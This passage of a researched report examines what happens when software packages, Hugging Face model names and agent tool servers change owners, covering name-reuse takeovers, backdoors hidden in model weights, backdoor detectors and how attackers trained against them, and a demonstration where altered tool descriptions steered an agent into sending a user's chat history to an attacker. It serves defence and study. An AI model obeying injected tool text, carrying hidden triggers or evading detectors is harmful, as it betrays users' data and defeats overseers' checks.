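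Stricter identity checks also lock out real owners. In *PyPI account recovery process triaging on halt*, a maintainer who lost access when their phone broke describes waiting more than three months for help, unable to update any project. PyPI has since reduced such delays. Maria (2026), in *Dispatch from PyPI Land*, reports that its support staff resolved 2,221 account recoveries in 2025 and now first look at a request after 1.5 days on average.

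### Deleted package names

When an owner deletes a project from PyPI, anyone else can register its name immediately. PyPI warns the owner of this, but the package's users may never hear about it. *Revival Hijack*, by the security company JFrog, describes a test of what those users would see. JFrog's researchers published version 1.0.0 of a package from one account, deleted the project, and published version 4.0.0 under the same name from another account. pip, the standard Python installer, listed the second package as an ordinary update and installed it without a warning.

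PyPI protects old versions by preventing anyone from reusing the filename of a deleted release. If version 1.0.0 was deleted, trying to install exactly that version will normally fail, but installing the latest version will download the stranger's code.

In 2024, JFrog counted 120,000 deleted package names that anyone could register. About 22,000 remained after it removed malicious packages and spam and kept only packages with more than 100,000 downloads or more than six months of activity. Owners deleted an average of 309 packages a month.

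To find out whether anyone still downloaded these packages, JFrog registered the most downloaded names and uploaded empty packages under them. The empty packages were downloaded almost 200,000 times in three months. Nearly 90% of those downloads were of jaydebeapi3, which a popular code editor was still recommending. The other packages had far fewer downloads, but even those show that computers keep trying to download a package years after its owner has deleted it.

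At least one attacker had already used the method. The owner of pingdomv3, a tool for a website-monitoring service, deleted the package on 30 March 2024. Almost immediately, a new account published the same code under that name with a higher version number. On 12 April the account released an update that checked whether it was running on a Jenkins server, which builds and tests software automatically. If it was, the update ran whatever code an outside server sent. JFrog's scanner detected the update that day, and PyPI removed the package and blocked the name.

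JFrog wants PyPI to stop anyone from reusing a deleted name. In *PEP 763*, a formal proposal to the Python community, Woodruff and Challande (2024) suggested preventing most deletions by letting owners delete a release only within 72 hours of uploading it. They withdrew the proposal in September 2025, after discussion made clear that a PEP might not be the right way to change PyPI's policies. No replacement seems to have followed.

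In one comparison of 13 package registries, nine restrict deletion. npm doesn't allow a package to be removed if others depend on it, so anyone can block a deletion by adding a dependency. By the end of 2023, a package called "everything" depended on every public npm package, which prevented all of them from being deleted.

### The case for allowing handovers

Forbidding handovers could prevent attacks like the one on event-stream, but it would also stop new maintainers from taking over abandoned packages that people still use. The maintainer of the Python package atomicwrites, for example, deleted it in July 2022, which broke other projects, and PyPI restored it with the maintainer's consent. Woodruff and Challande found that it still had around 4.5 million downloads a month in October 2024, although its maintainer had archived it. If someone finds a security flaw in such a package, a volunteer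 can publish a repaired copy under another name, but programs that depend on the old name will still get the flawed one.

A ban on transfers could even make takeovers easier, because a maintainer who cannot pass a package on may delete it instead, and on PyPI the first person to register the name then becomes its owner. Maintainers can avoid this by marking the project as archived, which PyPI has allowed since 2025. Archiving works well for a package that needs no more changes, but if the package does need a fix, nobody is there to make it.

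PyPI lets volunteers take over abandoned projects under strict conditions. PyPI's *Name Retention* defines a project as abandoned if it has had no release for twelve months, its owner has not been active on the project's home page, and the owner cannot be reached after at least three attempts over six weeks. A volunteer who wants to continue the project must show that they tried and failed to contact the owner, that they have made improvements in a separate copy, and why a new name would not work. PyPI never reassigns a name against the wishes of an owner it can reach.

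Maria reports that PyPI resolved about 500 requests for names in 2025, though this figure doesn't show how many ended in a transfer. In 2024 the backlog was 16 months long, so a project could go without fixes for over a year even if someone was willing to take it over.

The conditions test a volunteer's effort and competence much better than their honesty. Jia Tan could easily have shown improvements to the code. The procedure would not have covered XZ or event-stream anyway, because both owners were reachable and agreed to the change. PyPI's rules give little attention to friendly transfers, a gap that *PEP 541 and friendly PyPI transfers* describes in its account of taking over a package name for an employer. That handover went well. The old owner helped, and the new one promised to keep existing users' programs working for a while. PyPI could hardly investigate every such case, because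 it has over 700,000 projects and only one person on its safety team (Hopper, 2026, *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person*).

Registries can limit the harm without a ban. While the Python community was drafting the rules, Rose (2017), in *RFC 2*, objected that installers would fetch a different project under an abandoned name. Bussonnier (2017), in *RFC 2*, quotes a suggestion to lock the old releases and make the new owner start from a higher version number. Users could then stay below that number until they had decided whether to trust the new owner. PyPI's rules do not include this, but they do require evidence that nobody is using the old package before a different project can take its name.

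XZ Utils still needed help after the attack, as it had in 2022. Przymus and Durieux report that a long-term contributor to XZ and to Gentoo, a version of Linux, then became XZ's second maintainer. That was also a change of control, and without it Collin would have been maintaining XZ alone again.

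## What happens to a model's name when its owner leaves or transfers it?

A stranger can register the name of a deleted package on PyPI. Researchers found in 2025 that a stranger could also register the name of a deleted owner on the Hugging Face Hub, then recreate any of that owner's models under its old name.

A Python program usually fetches a model with a single line such as `from_pretrained("AIOrg/Translator_v1")`. The function downloads the newest version of the files in the Hub repository with that name and loads them. Developers normally list their software libraries in a file that a package manager reads, but models have no widely used equivalent, according to *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025), a study of 401 open-source projects. Those projects used 381 different models in 1,059 places. Some developers wrote the model names directly into the code, and others read them from configuration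 files or command-line options. A developer may therefore have to search the whole program to find out which model owners it depends on.

If the owner has deleted their account, the Hub returns a 404 ("not found") error and the download fails. If the owner has transferred the model to someone else, the Hub returns a 307 redirect to the model's new address. The library follows the redirect automatically, so the program receives the model from its new owner.

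Redirects used to be less reliable. *How to change your username*, a 2026 thread on Hugging Face's forum, describes a 2022 case in which a model's old name still worked in a browser but failed in `from_pretrained`. Hugging Face fixed a related fault in its download library in August 2022. The fix kept some developers' programs from breaking, but it also meant they could no longer learn from a failed download that a model had moved.

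### An acquisition and an abandoned name

Saraf and Balassiano (2025), security researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, explain the danger in *Model Namespace Reuse* with two invented companies. DentalAI publishes toothfAIry, a model that finds cavities in dental images, and medical software fetches it as DentalAI/toothfAIry. A competitor, Dentalligence, then buys DentalAI and moves its models to the Dentalligence organization on the Hub. The administrators delete the old DentalAI organization because nobody needs it any more.

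The medical software keeps working because the Hub redirects each request for DentalAI/toothfAIry to Dentalligence/toothfAIry. But the name DentalAI is now free. An attacker registers it and creates a repository called toothfAIry. Since a repository now exists at the old address, the Hub stops redirecting and delivers the attacker's files. The software loads them the next time it downloads the model.

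Control of what DentalAI/toothfAIry delivers passed first to a legitimate buyer and then to an attacker, and the developers who rely on it could have missed both changes. If DentalAI had closed without selling its models, downloads would have failed until the attacker recreated the repository, and some developers would probably have looked for the reason. A transfer causes no outage. Before the attack, a developer who opens the old address in a browser can still find two signs of trouble: the Hub leads to a different owner, and the old owner's page no longer exists.

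The administrators could have prevented the takeover by leaving the empty DentalAI organization in place, so that nobody else could register its name.

Hugging Face seems to want new repositories to take precedence over redirects. In *How to prevent automatic redirection of repo url?*, a user had renamed a repository, deleted it and created a new one under the original name, but the browser still went to the deleted one. According to the reply, the browser's stored data caused the problem, and a change to the Hub should fix it permanently. Giving new repositories precedence helps owners who reuse their own names, but it also helps strangers who take over someone else's.

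GitHub makes a different choice for actions, which are reusable steps in automated workflows. According to GitHub's *Renaming a repository*, calls to an action in a renamed repository are not redirected, so any workflow that uses it fails with the error "repository not found". The failure inconveniences developers but alerts them that something has changed.

### Takeovers on Google's and Microsoft's platforms

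Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on two commercial services. One was Google's Vertex AI, whose Model Garden lets customers run models directly from Hugging Face. A green check mark next to a model means Google has verified that it can run there. They found several models that still had the mark after their owners had deleted their organizations.

The researchers registered one of the vacant names and recreated the model with added code that connected the machine running it to their own server. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they could run commands on that machine. The commands ran in a container, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of Google Cloud, so a real attacker would have had to escape it to do wider damage.

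In the other test, the researchers used a vacant name from the model catalogue of Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. They gained the same permissions as the Azure endpoint running the model, which could help an attacker reach the rest of a customer's Azure environment. They later removed the harmful code from both models. The method worked in both tests, but Saraf and Balassiano report no case of a criminal using it.

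The researchers told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans every day for models whose owner no longer exists on Hugging Face. It marks them "verification unsuccessful", and customers can no longer deploy them to Vertex AI. A daily scan works well when a name stays vacant for a while, but it could miss an attacker who registers the name within hours of its deletion, unless Google also checks that the current owner is the one it originally verified. The researchers also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but they describe no fix by either company, and when they published their findings in September 2025 they wrote that the risk remained.

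### How far an old name can spread

To see who else was exposed, Saraf and Balassiano searched GitHub for code that fetches models from Hugging Face and checked whether the model owners' names were available. They found thousands of vulnerable repositories, including some well-known projects. Some of the names were defaults, used when a program's user doesn't choose a model.

The problem also affects other catalogues. Kaggle, a data-science site owned by Google, offers thousands of models from Hugging Face, and the researchers found that several of them had reusable names. Someone who gets a model from Kaggle may never have visited Hugging Face, let alone checked whether the model's owner still has an account there.

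*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) measured how widely developers reuse model names. It searched for references to 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged as unsafe, and found 21,313 in 5,040 GitHub repositories. That total somewhat overstates how much working software is exposed, because the most-referenced model, with 976 mentions, is one that Hugging Face made for testing. Another model, a sentiment classifier, appeared in 449 repositories and 82 applications on Hugging Face. The study did not look at changes of owner, but if the classifier's name passed to a stranger, the developers of all those projects would need to check their code.

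Nguyen and colleagues also looked for recurring patterns in how 817 of the repositories used the names. Many passed the name directly to the function that downloads or loads the model. Some first checked a condition, such as whether a copy was already on the computer. None of the patterns included a check of the model's digest or origin. The method kept only the most common patterns for each software framework, so it could have missed a few projects that did make such checks.

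Developers also seldom revisit their choice of models. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,988 releases of 323 projects. The projects added, removed or replaced a model in 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next (about 14%), and changed their libraries three times as often. As the projects grew, they mostly added models and kept the old ones, so a program can keep requesting a model long after its developers last thought about who owns it.

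Applications hosted on Hugging Face have a related weakness. Each also has an owner and a title, but its direct web address joins them with a hyphen, so green-lab/demo and green/lab-demo would have the same address. An attacker could therefore claim a deleted application's address without registering its old owner's name. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) counted 5,069 deleted applications during 30 days of monitoring in April and May 2025. It found nine outside websites that still displayed a deleted application whose address an attacker could take over.

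### Which names Hugging Face protects

Hugging Face had known about the problem since at least 2023. In October of that year, Legit Security's *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted* described how its researchers took over sberbank-ai, the former name of an organization called ai-forever. The organization's models had been downloaded more than 250,000 times. To find other vulnerable names, the researchers collected old model lists from the Internet Archive and checked which of the listed models now redirected. They found tens of vulnerable accounts and suspected there were many more, since the archive had not saved every page.

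Hugging Face replied that it already protected popular names. The Information's *Watch Out for Model Hijacking* reports that the company automatically retired the old names of the most popular models and datasets so that nobody else could register them. This process had missed sberbank-ai, which Hugging Face then blocked by hand.

Hugging Face's public documentation covers only part of this question. When an owner renames or transfers a single repository, Hugging Face promises to redirect the old address and preserve the likes and download counts. For renaming a whole organization, a forum user who was not on Hugging Face's staff reported in *How to change your username* in July 2026 that they could find no public rule on whether the old names keep working, for how long, or whether anyone else can register them. Hugging Face's staff said in 2021 that renaming an organization did not create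 redirects, but the Hub has changed a great deal since then.

Users therefore can't tell from public information which deleted names a stranger can register today. Hugging Face may have reserved more of them since Unit 42's tests, but it has not publicly promised to, so it is safer to assume that a vacant name can be taken.

According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, one user cannot transfer a repository directly to another. To move it between organizations, a person needs administrator rights in the old one and at least write access in the new one. These rules stop outsiders from moving a model, but a willing seller can easily get around them. The seller can move the model to an organization that both parties belong to, and the buyer, as an administrator there, can then move it to their own account. The seller could also make the buyer an administrator of the existing organization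 and leave, which keeps the model's name the same, so users see neither a 404 nor a redirect.

A name may not belong to the group that users expect, even if nobody has given it up. In May 2025, Kastner told other Debian developers that the name "debian" was already taken on Hugging Face (Kastner, 2025, *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*). It was apparently not linked to the project's domain, debian.org. Kastner created a temporary organization called DebianOrg while asking Hugging Face for the name "debian".

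### Fetching by name, branch or commit

A developer can choose which version of a model the Hub delivers by setting `revision` to a branch, a tag or a commit. A branch is a line of development, usually called "main", that moves forward with each change. A tag is a label, such as "v1.0.0", for a particular version, but the owner can move it to a different one. A commit is a single recorded state of the repository, identified by a digest that depends on the files and their history.

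| What the code specifies | If the owner publishes a new version | If a stranger takes over the name | If the repository disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name alone | Downloads the new version | Downloads the stranger's files | Fails |
| Name and branch | Downloads the new version | Downloads the stranger's files if the branch exists | Fails |
| Name and tag | Keeps the old version unless the owner moves the tag | Downloads the stranger's files if the stranger creates the same tag | Fails |
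| Name and commit | Keeps the old version | Fails, unless the stranger has uploaded the original history | Fails |
| The user's own copy | Keeps the old version | Keeps the old version | Keeps the old version |

If the medical software in the DentalAI example had pinned the model to a specific commit, the download would have failed because the attacker's repository would not have contained that commit, and the developers would have had a reason to investigate. If the attacker had uploaded toothfAIry's complete original history to make the download work, the software would have received the original files. Legit Security reports that Hugging Face officially recommends pinning for this reason.

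Few projects follow the recommendation. In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel searched the 50,000 top open-source repositories on GitHub and found 1,668 that used Hugging Face's libraries. They rated 1,618 of them unsafe, 48 partly safe and two safe. Developers of an "unsafe" project would receive whatever files the current owner published, though the project may not have downloaded anything harmful. Hinds and Kammel also added a check for unpinned downloads to Bandit, a free tool that looks for security mistakes in Python code.

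A project can pin one download to a specific commit and leave another unpinned. Many programs fetch a language model and its tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces the model can process, with separate lines of code, and each line must specify its own commit. Some also load an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a larger model behaves. The adapter and the larger model may have different owners, and either owner's name can pass to someone else.

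Pinned software also misses fixes, possibly for a long time, because developers rarely change their models. A developer needs to examine a newer commit before choosing it, because pinning after a hostile update keeps the hostile files in place. Nguyen and colleagues note that package registries have tools that warn developers about known security flaws in the versions they use. They found no mature equivalent for models, so a developer may not learn that a pinned model needs replacing.

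Developers who don't want to pin can at least replace an old name with the current one when they notice a redirect, as Legit Security advises. Their software would then download Dentalligence/toothfAIry, and whoever registered DentalAI could no longer affect it. The software would still receive every update that Dentalligence published.

### Keeping a copy

A pin cannot restore a deleted repository. For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning the model for harmful content and then copying it to storage the user controls. The copy stays available whatever happens to the original owner, but someone has to store it and decide when to update it. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 14 gigabytes.

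A company can also run its own server between its developers and the Hub, as JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* describes. The server keeps a copy of each model developers request, so they can keep using the copy if the original disappears. This doesn't help with a model that nobody at the company has requested before. If an attacker has already taken over the model's old name, the server will fetch and store the attacker's version.

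Hugging Face also lets users duplicate most repositories on the Hub under their own name, but not some, including those that require permission to download. Duplicating a model combines its entire history into a single commit with a new identifier. Anyone who switches to the duplicate therefore needs to pin the new commit, and should compare the files with the original's while the original still exists.

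## Can a new owner change how a model behaves without anyone noticing?

A developer who has pinned a model to one commit will eventually want a newer version, and by then the model may have a new owner who could have changed any file in the repository. Most of the files are text, which the developer can compare with the old version. But the weights are billions of numbers, and an owner can hide a behaviour in them that ordinary tests are unlikely to find.

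### What an update can alter

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two threats. An attacker can put malicious code in a model's files that runs when the model is loaded, or can train a harmful behaviour into the weights. Unit 42's researchers used the first method when they took over vacant names. Malware scanners look for malicious code, but they can't recognise learned behaviour.

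| Part of the repository | What it does | Can it run code on the user's machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in a pickle file | Determine how the model responds | Yes, on loading, unless the loader blocks it |
| Weights in a safetensors file | Determine how the model responds | No |
| Tokenizer | Converts text into numbered pieces and back | Not usually, though some models have their own tokenizer code |
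| Chat template | Combines instructions and messages into the text the model receives | Only through a flaw in the program that processes it |
| Configuration | Sets the model's structure and default settings | No, but it can direct the loader to bundled code |
| Bundled code | Runs models that the standard library doesn't support | Yes, if the user allows it |
| Model card and licence | Describe the model and the terms of use | No |

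Pickle is Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding those objects, and an attacker can add an instruction that runs any command. A safetensors file contains only the model's weights, stored as blocks of numbers, and a list of their names, sizes and positions. The loader copies the weights into memory without executing anything. Converting a poisoned model from pickle to safetensors would remove any code hidden in the file, but it would not change the weights or any behaviour hidden in them.

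Safetensors protects only the weight files. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs Python code from a model's repository if the developer has turned on the `trust_remote_code` option. The option stays on when the model changes owners. Unless the developer has pinned a commit, the library will download and run the new owner's code, printing only a warning that the files are new.

An owner can also change a model's answers without touching the weights. A chat template could add a hidden instruction to every conversation, such as to recommend a certain product, and the digest of the weights would stay the same. A modified tokenizer could give the model different words from the ones the user typed. Templates are small programs, so Transformers runs them in a restricted environment. In 2024 llama-cpp-python, another tool for running models, lacked that restriction, and a malicious template could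 run commands on the user's computer until the developers fixed the flaw.

### Why weights are harder to review than code

Anyone who read the Essential Plugin release could have found the 191 lines that its buyer added. But a developer who compares two versions of a model's weights learns only which numbers changed. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) can slightly change nearly all the numbers, and no single number corresponds to a rule such as "leak the password when this phrase appears".

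A digest shows whether a model's weights have changed and a signature shows who vouches for them, but neither shows whether the model's behavior has changed. The size of the change is also a poor guide, because a backdoor can alter far fewer weights than an honest update usually does. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) made the language model Phi-2 produce a chosen word in response to a trigger by changing about 5,600 of its 2.78 billion parameters, or 0.0002%.

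However, weights are partly readable. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtracted a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and found that the main directions of the difference corresponded to newly learned behaviours. In commercial models, the method showed that training had focused on skills such as solving mathematical problems or writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. But it can detect only behaviours that occur in the auditor's sample of prompts, as Khilar (2026) notes in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*.

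### How little poisoned data is enough, and how long its effects last

Researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a *backdoor*. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or date, and then does what the attacker trained it to do.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples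 to 100,000.

A hostile owner controls all the training data anyway, so this finding matters most for honest owners. Someone who buys a model and fine-tunes it on data collected from strangers could add a backdoor without knowing it.

Further training weakens backdoors but doesn't reliably remove them. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on clean data, the trigger slowly became less effective. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that made a model reveal its confidential instructions. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted the articles almost as well as one with no backdoor (91.55% against 91.68%), so its performance on the task would have given a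 new owner no reason to suspect a problem.

An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive later training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter model that developers might adapt into a programming agent. After the developer's fine-tuning, an ordinary backdoor worked 20% of the time, while one designed to last worked 74% of the time. With the addition of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards, the rates were 20% and 76%.

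*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that specialised methods remove backdoors better than ordinary safety training does. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that complete removal is still an unsolved problem in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which summarises a research programme on backdoors that a US intelligence research agency began in 2019. A developer who finds a backdoor is therefore safer going back to an earlier clean version than trying to repair the new one.

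### How well detectors work

The scanner with the best evidence so far comes from Microsoft. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works because backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs under different settings. These outputs often include pieces of the poisoned examples. The scanner picks out recurring fragments and checks whether each one affects the model's internal processing as a trigger would, for instance by making its output unusually predictable. It then adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and reports a backdoor if one of them sharply changes the answers. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the behaviour.

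Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) compare a suspect model with a clean one in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations (the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt) on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Then they run both models on a wider collection of prompts and look for those where the activations still differ. One of their test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The activations also differed noticeably on general questions about Harry Potter, even though these did not trigger the backdoor, so an auditor would have known to investigate that topic.

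Khilar's method checks the suspect model without running it. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference in the early layers responds to each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. Any fine-tuning makes some fragments score highly, so the method compares the scores with those of at least five clean fine-tuned versions. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top result out of 49,152 was "ledger".

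| Detector | Models tested | Backdoors found | False alarms on clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 that gave a fixed response; 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code | 0 of 13 |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | 7 to 9 billion parameters | Related prompts ranked above chance for all 8 | No overall rate measured |
| Khilar | Two families, both under 1 billion parameters | 14 of 14 ordinary ones; none when the attacker trained against the method | 0 of 6 in a version adjusted for differences in training |
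| Tanveer | 22 models | 4 of 5 | All 17 labelled "suspicious" |

Tanveer's scanner labeled the fifth backdoored model "suspicious", but it gave the 17 clean models the same label, so that label would not help anyone decide whether to accept an update.

Zero false alarms among 13 models is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about 5% of the time. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, counted 505,277 active language models on Hugging Face in December 2025, so even a 1% false-alarm rate could mean investigating about 5,000 harmless models.

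Researchers built most of the backdoors in these tests themselves, and real attackers may hide theirs better. Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, tried to work out triggers when they already knew what the backdoor did, and succeeded with simple examples but failed in more realistic settings. The tested models were also small compared with the largest open-weight models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters. Reese and colleagues found that methods based on weights become much less effective on large, complex models. They found that searching for triggers works better but needs far more computing power, and they considered traditional detection infeasible for today's large language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues' results, published about two weeks later, suggest that this was somewhat too pessimistic for models of up to 14 billion parameters and for simple triggers.

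Detection is harder when the attacker knows how the detector works. Khilar trained backdoored models with a penalty for showing the pattern that the method looks for. The method then found none of the triggers, and the backdoors worked as well as before. Haselhorst and colleagues' detector did better. At the strongest setting they tried, evading it reduced the backdoor's success from 100% to between 13% and 35%, but they tested this on only one backdoor. Their detector also has trouble with triggers that are arbitrary strings of characters, because no ordinary prompt resembles them.

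There may be no complete solution. Khilar reviews mathematical proofs that, for certain kinds of neural network, someone who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Another argument is that backdoors learned from poisoned examples must be recoverable, because an auditor can learn anything a model can learn this way. This is somewhat reassuring about poisoned training data, but less so about a hostile owner, who can edit the weights directly.

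Even a real trigger doesn't prove that the owner is hostile. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop similar weaknesses on their own by learning false shortcuts from their training data.

### What to check after an update

The easiest check is to compare the text files between versions. A developer can usually see any changes to the bundled code, chat template or default settings and ask why they were made. Checking the weights requires testing the model's behaviour.

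A *regression test* gives the old and new versions the same fixed set of prompts and compares the answers. It's good at catching changes that show up in ordinary answers, such as lower accuracy, new refusals or advertising. It's much worse at finding backdoors, because a backdoor stays hidden unless a test prompt contains its trigger. If one in 100,000 ordinary prompts contains the trigger, a test with 1,000 randomly chosen prompts has about a 1% chance of including such a prompt. A service that handles a million prompts would receive about ten.

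Standard benchmarks have the same weakness. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), models with a backdoor for stealing data scored less than 1% lower than the originals on a common test of conversation. On eight fixed prompts, Tanveer's altered Phi-2 had the same most likely next word as the original at every position tested. Two harmless versions of GPT-2, an older model, trained identically except for the random starting point, differed from each other about 3,770 times as much as the two versions of Phi-2 did. Comparing measurements from different models is rough, but the altered Phi-2 would probably have passed a test lenient enough to allow for ordinary retraining.

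For agents, the test should compare actions as well as answers. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent whose backdoor adds a hidden tool call that sends data out, while the user sees the same response as before. A developer who compared only the responses would miss the hidden call, but a full record of tool calls would show it if the test happened to include the backdoor's trigger.

Comparing activations can reveal more, because prompts that are only related to a backdoor's trigger may also stand out. The former owner's last version is a natural reference model, provided it was clean. The comparison requires access to both versions' weights and a short training run for each audit. It produces a ranked list of prompts for a person to investigate. Large differences may also appear when an honest owner has taught the model a new skill. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result does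 not prove there is no backdoor.

Monitoring a model while it runs may be easier than finding the trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple classifiers could detect when known test models were about to misbehave from their activations, with scores above 99%, where chance is 50%. The test models were built for research, so hostile ones may be harder to catch.

Another kind of test checks whether the new version descends from the model its owner names as its base. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) recommends running this check on updates as well as on the first delivery. Two models with a common origin usually have similar weights, even after fine-tuning. *modelDNA* (2026) describes a tool that compares samples of those weights, using 100 to 300 megabytes (about 1–2%) from a 7-billion-parameter model. Its designers considered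 a false accusation worse than a missed match.

The accuracy of such tests is hard to measure because reliable records of which models derive from which are rare. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) assembled 383 parent-child pairs from 57 base models, but it had to rely on uploaders' statements and similarities between weights. A lineage test can detect that a new owner has replaced a model with an unrelated one, but it can't show that a real descendant is safe, since a backdoored fine-tuned version of the old model is still its descendant.

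### How a change reaches other people's copies

Many people use a copy of a model that someone else has modified. The copy may be fine-tuned for a task, *merged* with other models by combining their weights, or *quantised*, which means storing the weights less precisely to save memory. Most copies contain their own weights, so a hostile update to the original doesn't affect them until someone rebuilds them from the new version. An adapter, which runs on top of the base model, is more exposed because the program that uses it may download the latest base model each time it starts.

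Modifying a model can also activate a backdoor that was inactive in the original. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) found that a model could pass targeted checks at full precision and misbehave once quantised. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) studied backdoors that activate when someone merges the model with another. One such 8-billion-parameter model never misbehaved in the tests as published, and misbehaved in fewer than 1% of cases after light fine-tuning. After quantisation, it misbehaved in 72.5% of cases without the trigger and 91.7% with it. Quantisation also weakened the original model's safety training, so the backdoor may not account for the whole increase. Developers should therefore test the exact copy they plan to run. A quantised copy won't match the original's digest.

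If a model turns out to have a backdoor, the makers of every model derived from it need to know. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the base model, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* cites an earlier count in which more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face had no documented parent.

Ajibode and colleagues asked 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them in software how they deal with this. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. Publishers most often complained that the information was scattered across several sites (54%), while users most often complained that the creators had not documented the base model (45%). Most publishers and 40% of users relied on the Hub's labels and model cards to verify a base model, and a new owner can edit both. 24% of publishers and 15% of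 users audited the model by hand or inspected its weights. About 7% of the publishers and 5% of the users the researchers contacted took part, so these figures may not represent developers in general.

Both groups responded to a suspected flaw in a base model more by testing their own models' behaviour than by tracing which of them were built on it. Testing works for a visible flaw such as bias, but to find a backdoor they would also need to know its trigger.

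## What does an agent notice when its tool server changes hands?

In most cases, neither an agent nor its user will notice the sale of a tool server that runs on its operator's own machines. The user sees a web address, a list of tools and the results they return, and a new owner can keep all of these the same. The user may also have no files to compare, whereas someone who doubts an updated model can compare its files with the previous ones.

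### How an agent uses a tool server

The agent runs in a program called the *client*, which first asks the server which tools it offers. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and an *input schema*, which lists the information the tool accepts. The client gives these definitions to the model. VS Code, for example, adds the definitions of all available tools to the prompt with the user's question, according to GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*. The model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs, the client sends the request, and the server acts on it with the access the user has granted.

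Because the model reads tool descriptions as part of its prompt, whoever writes them can influence everything the agent does, including how it uses other servers' tools. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) recounts an April 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs. The company's server first offered a harmless tool, then changed the tool's description. The new description manipulated the agent into using a separate, trusted WhatsApp tool to send the user's chat history to an attacker.

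The model receives only the current tool definitions, not earlier versions, and they don't identify the server's owner. Any warning about a change therefore has to come from the client or a registry.

### Local and hosted servers

A *local* server runs on the user's computer. Its code normally changes only when someone installs a different release, so a user can pin the version and inspect the files. But many people don't pin it. An example in the VS Code documentation starts a server with the command `npx -y @microsoft/mcp-server-playwright`, which names an npm package but no version, so a later start may download a newer release. The documentation also warns that local servers can run any code on the machine, so whoever takes over the package may be able to take over its users' computers.

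A *hosted* server runs on its operator's machines, and the client reaches it at a web address. The operator can replace the code between calls without publishing a release. A hosted server can't directly run programs on the user's computer, but its owner receives whatever the agent sends and can put instructions for the agent in the tools' descriptions and results. The owner may also hold login tokens for the user's other accounts. A buyer can gain all of this for every user on the day of the sale.

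Websites had the same problem before agents did. Polyfill.io was a free service that supplied JavaScript to help older browsers display newer pages. Site owners linked to it in their pages, and each visitor's browser fetched the code from the service. In February 2024 a company called Funnull bought the domain and the project's GitHub account. In June the security company Sansec reported that the service was sending some mobile visitors to a betting site, and that more than 100,000 websites used it. The harmful code ran only on certain phones at certain hours and avoided visitors who seemed to be site administrators, so the people who could remove the link were unlikely to see the problem.

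Site owners could hardly have pinned the code, because polyfill.io sent different files to different browsers. Their best warning came from Andrew Betts, who had created the project and told them in February to stop using it. The registrar shut down the domain within days of Sansec's report, which stopped the attack on every site at once. In such a case, hosted code has this one advantage over a malicious package, which stays on people's computers until they remove it.

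### Names in the official registry

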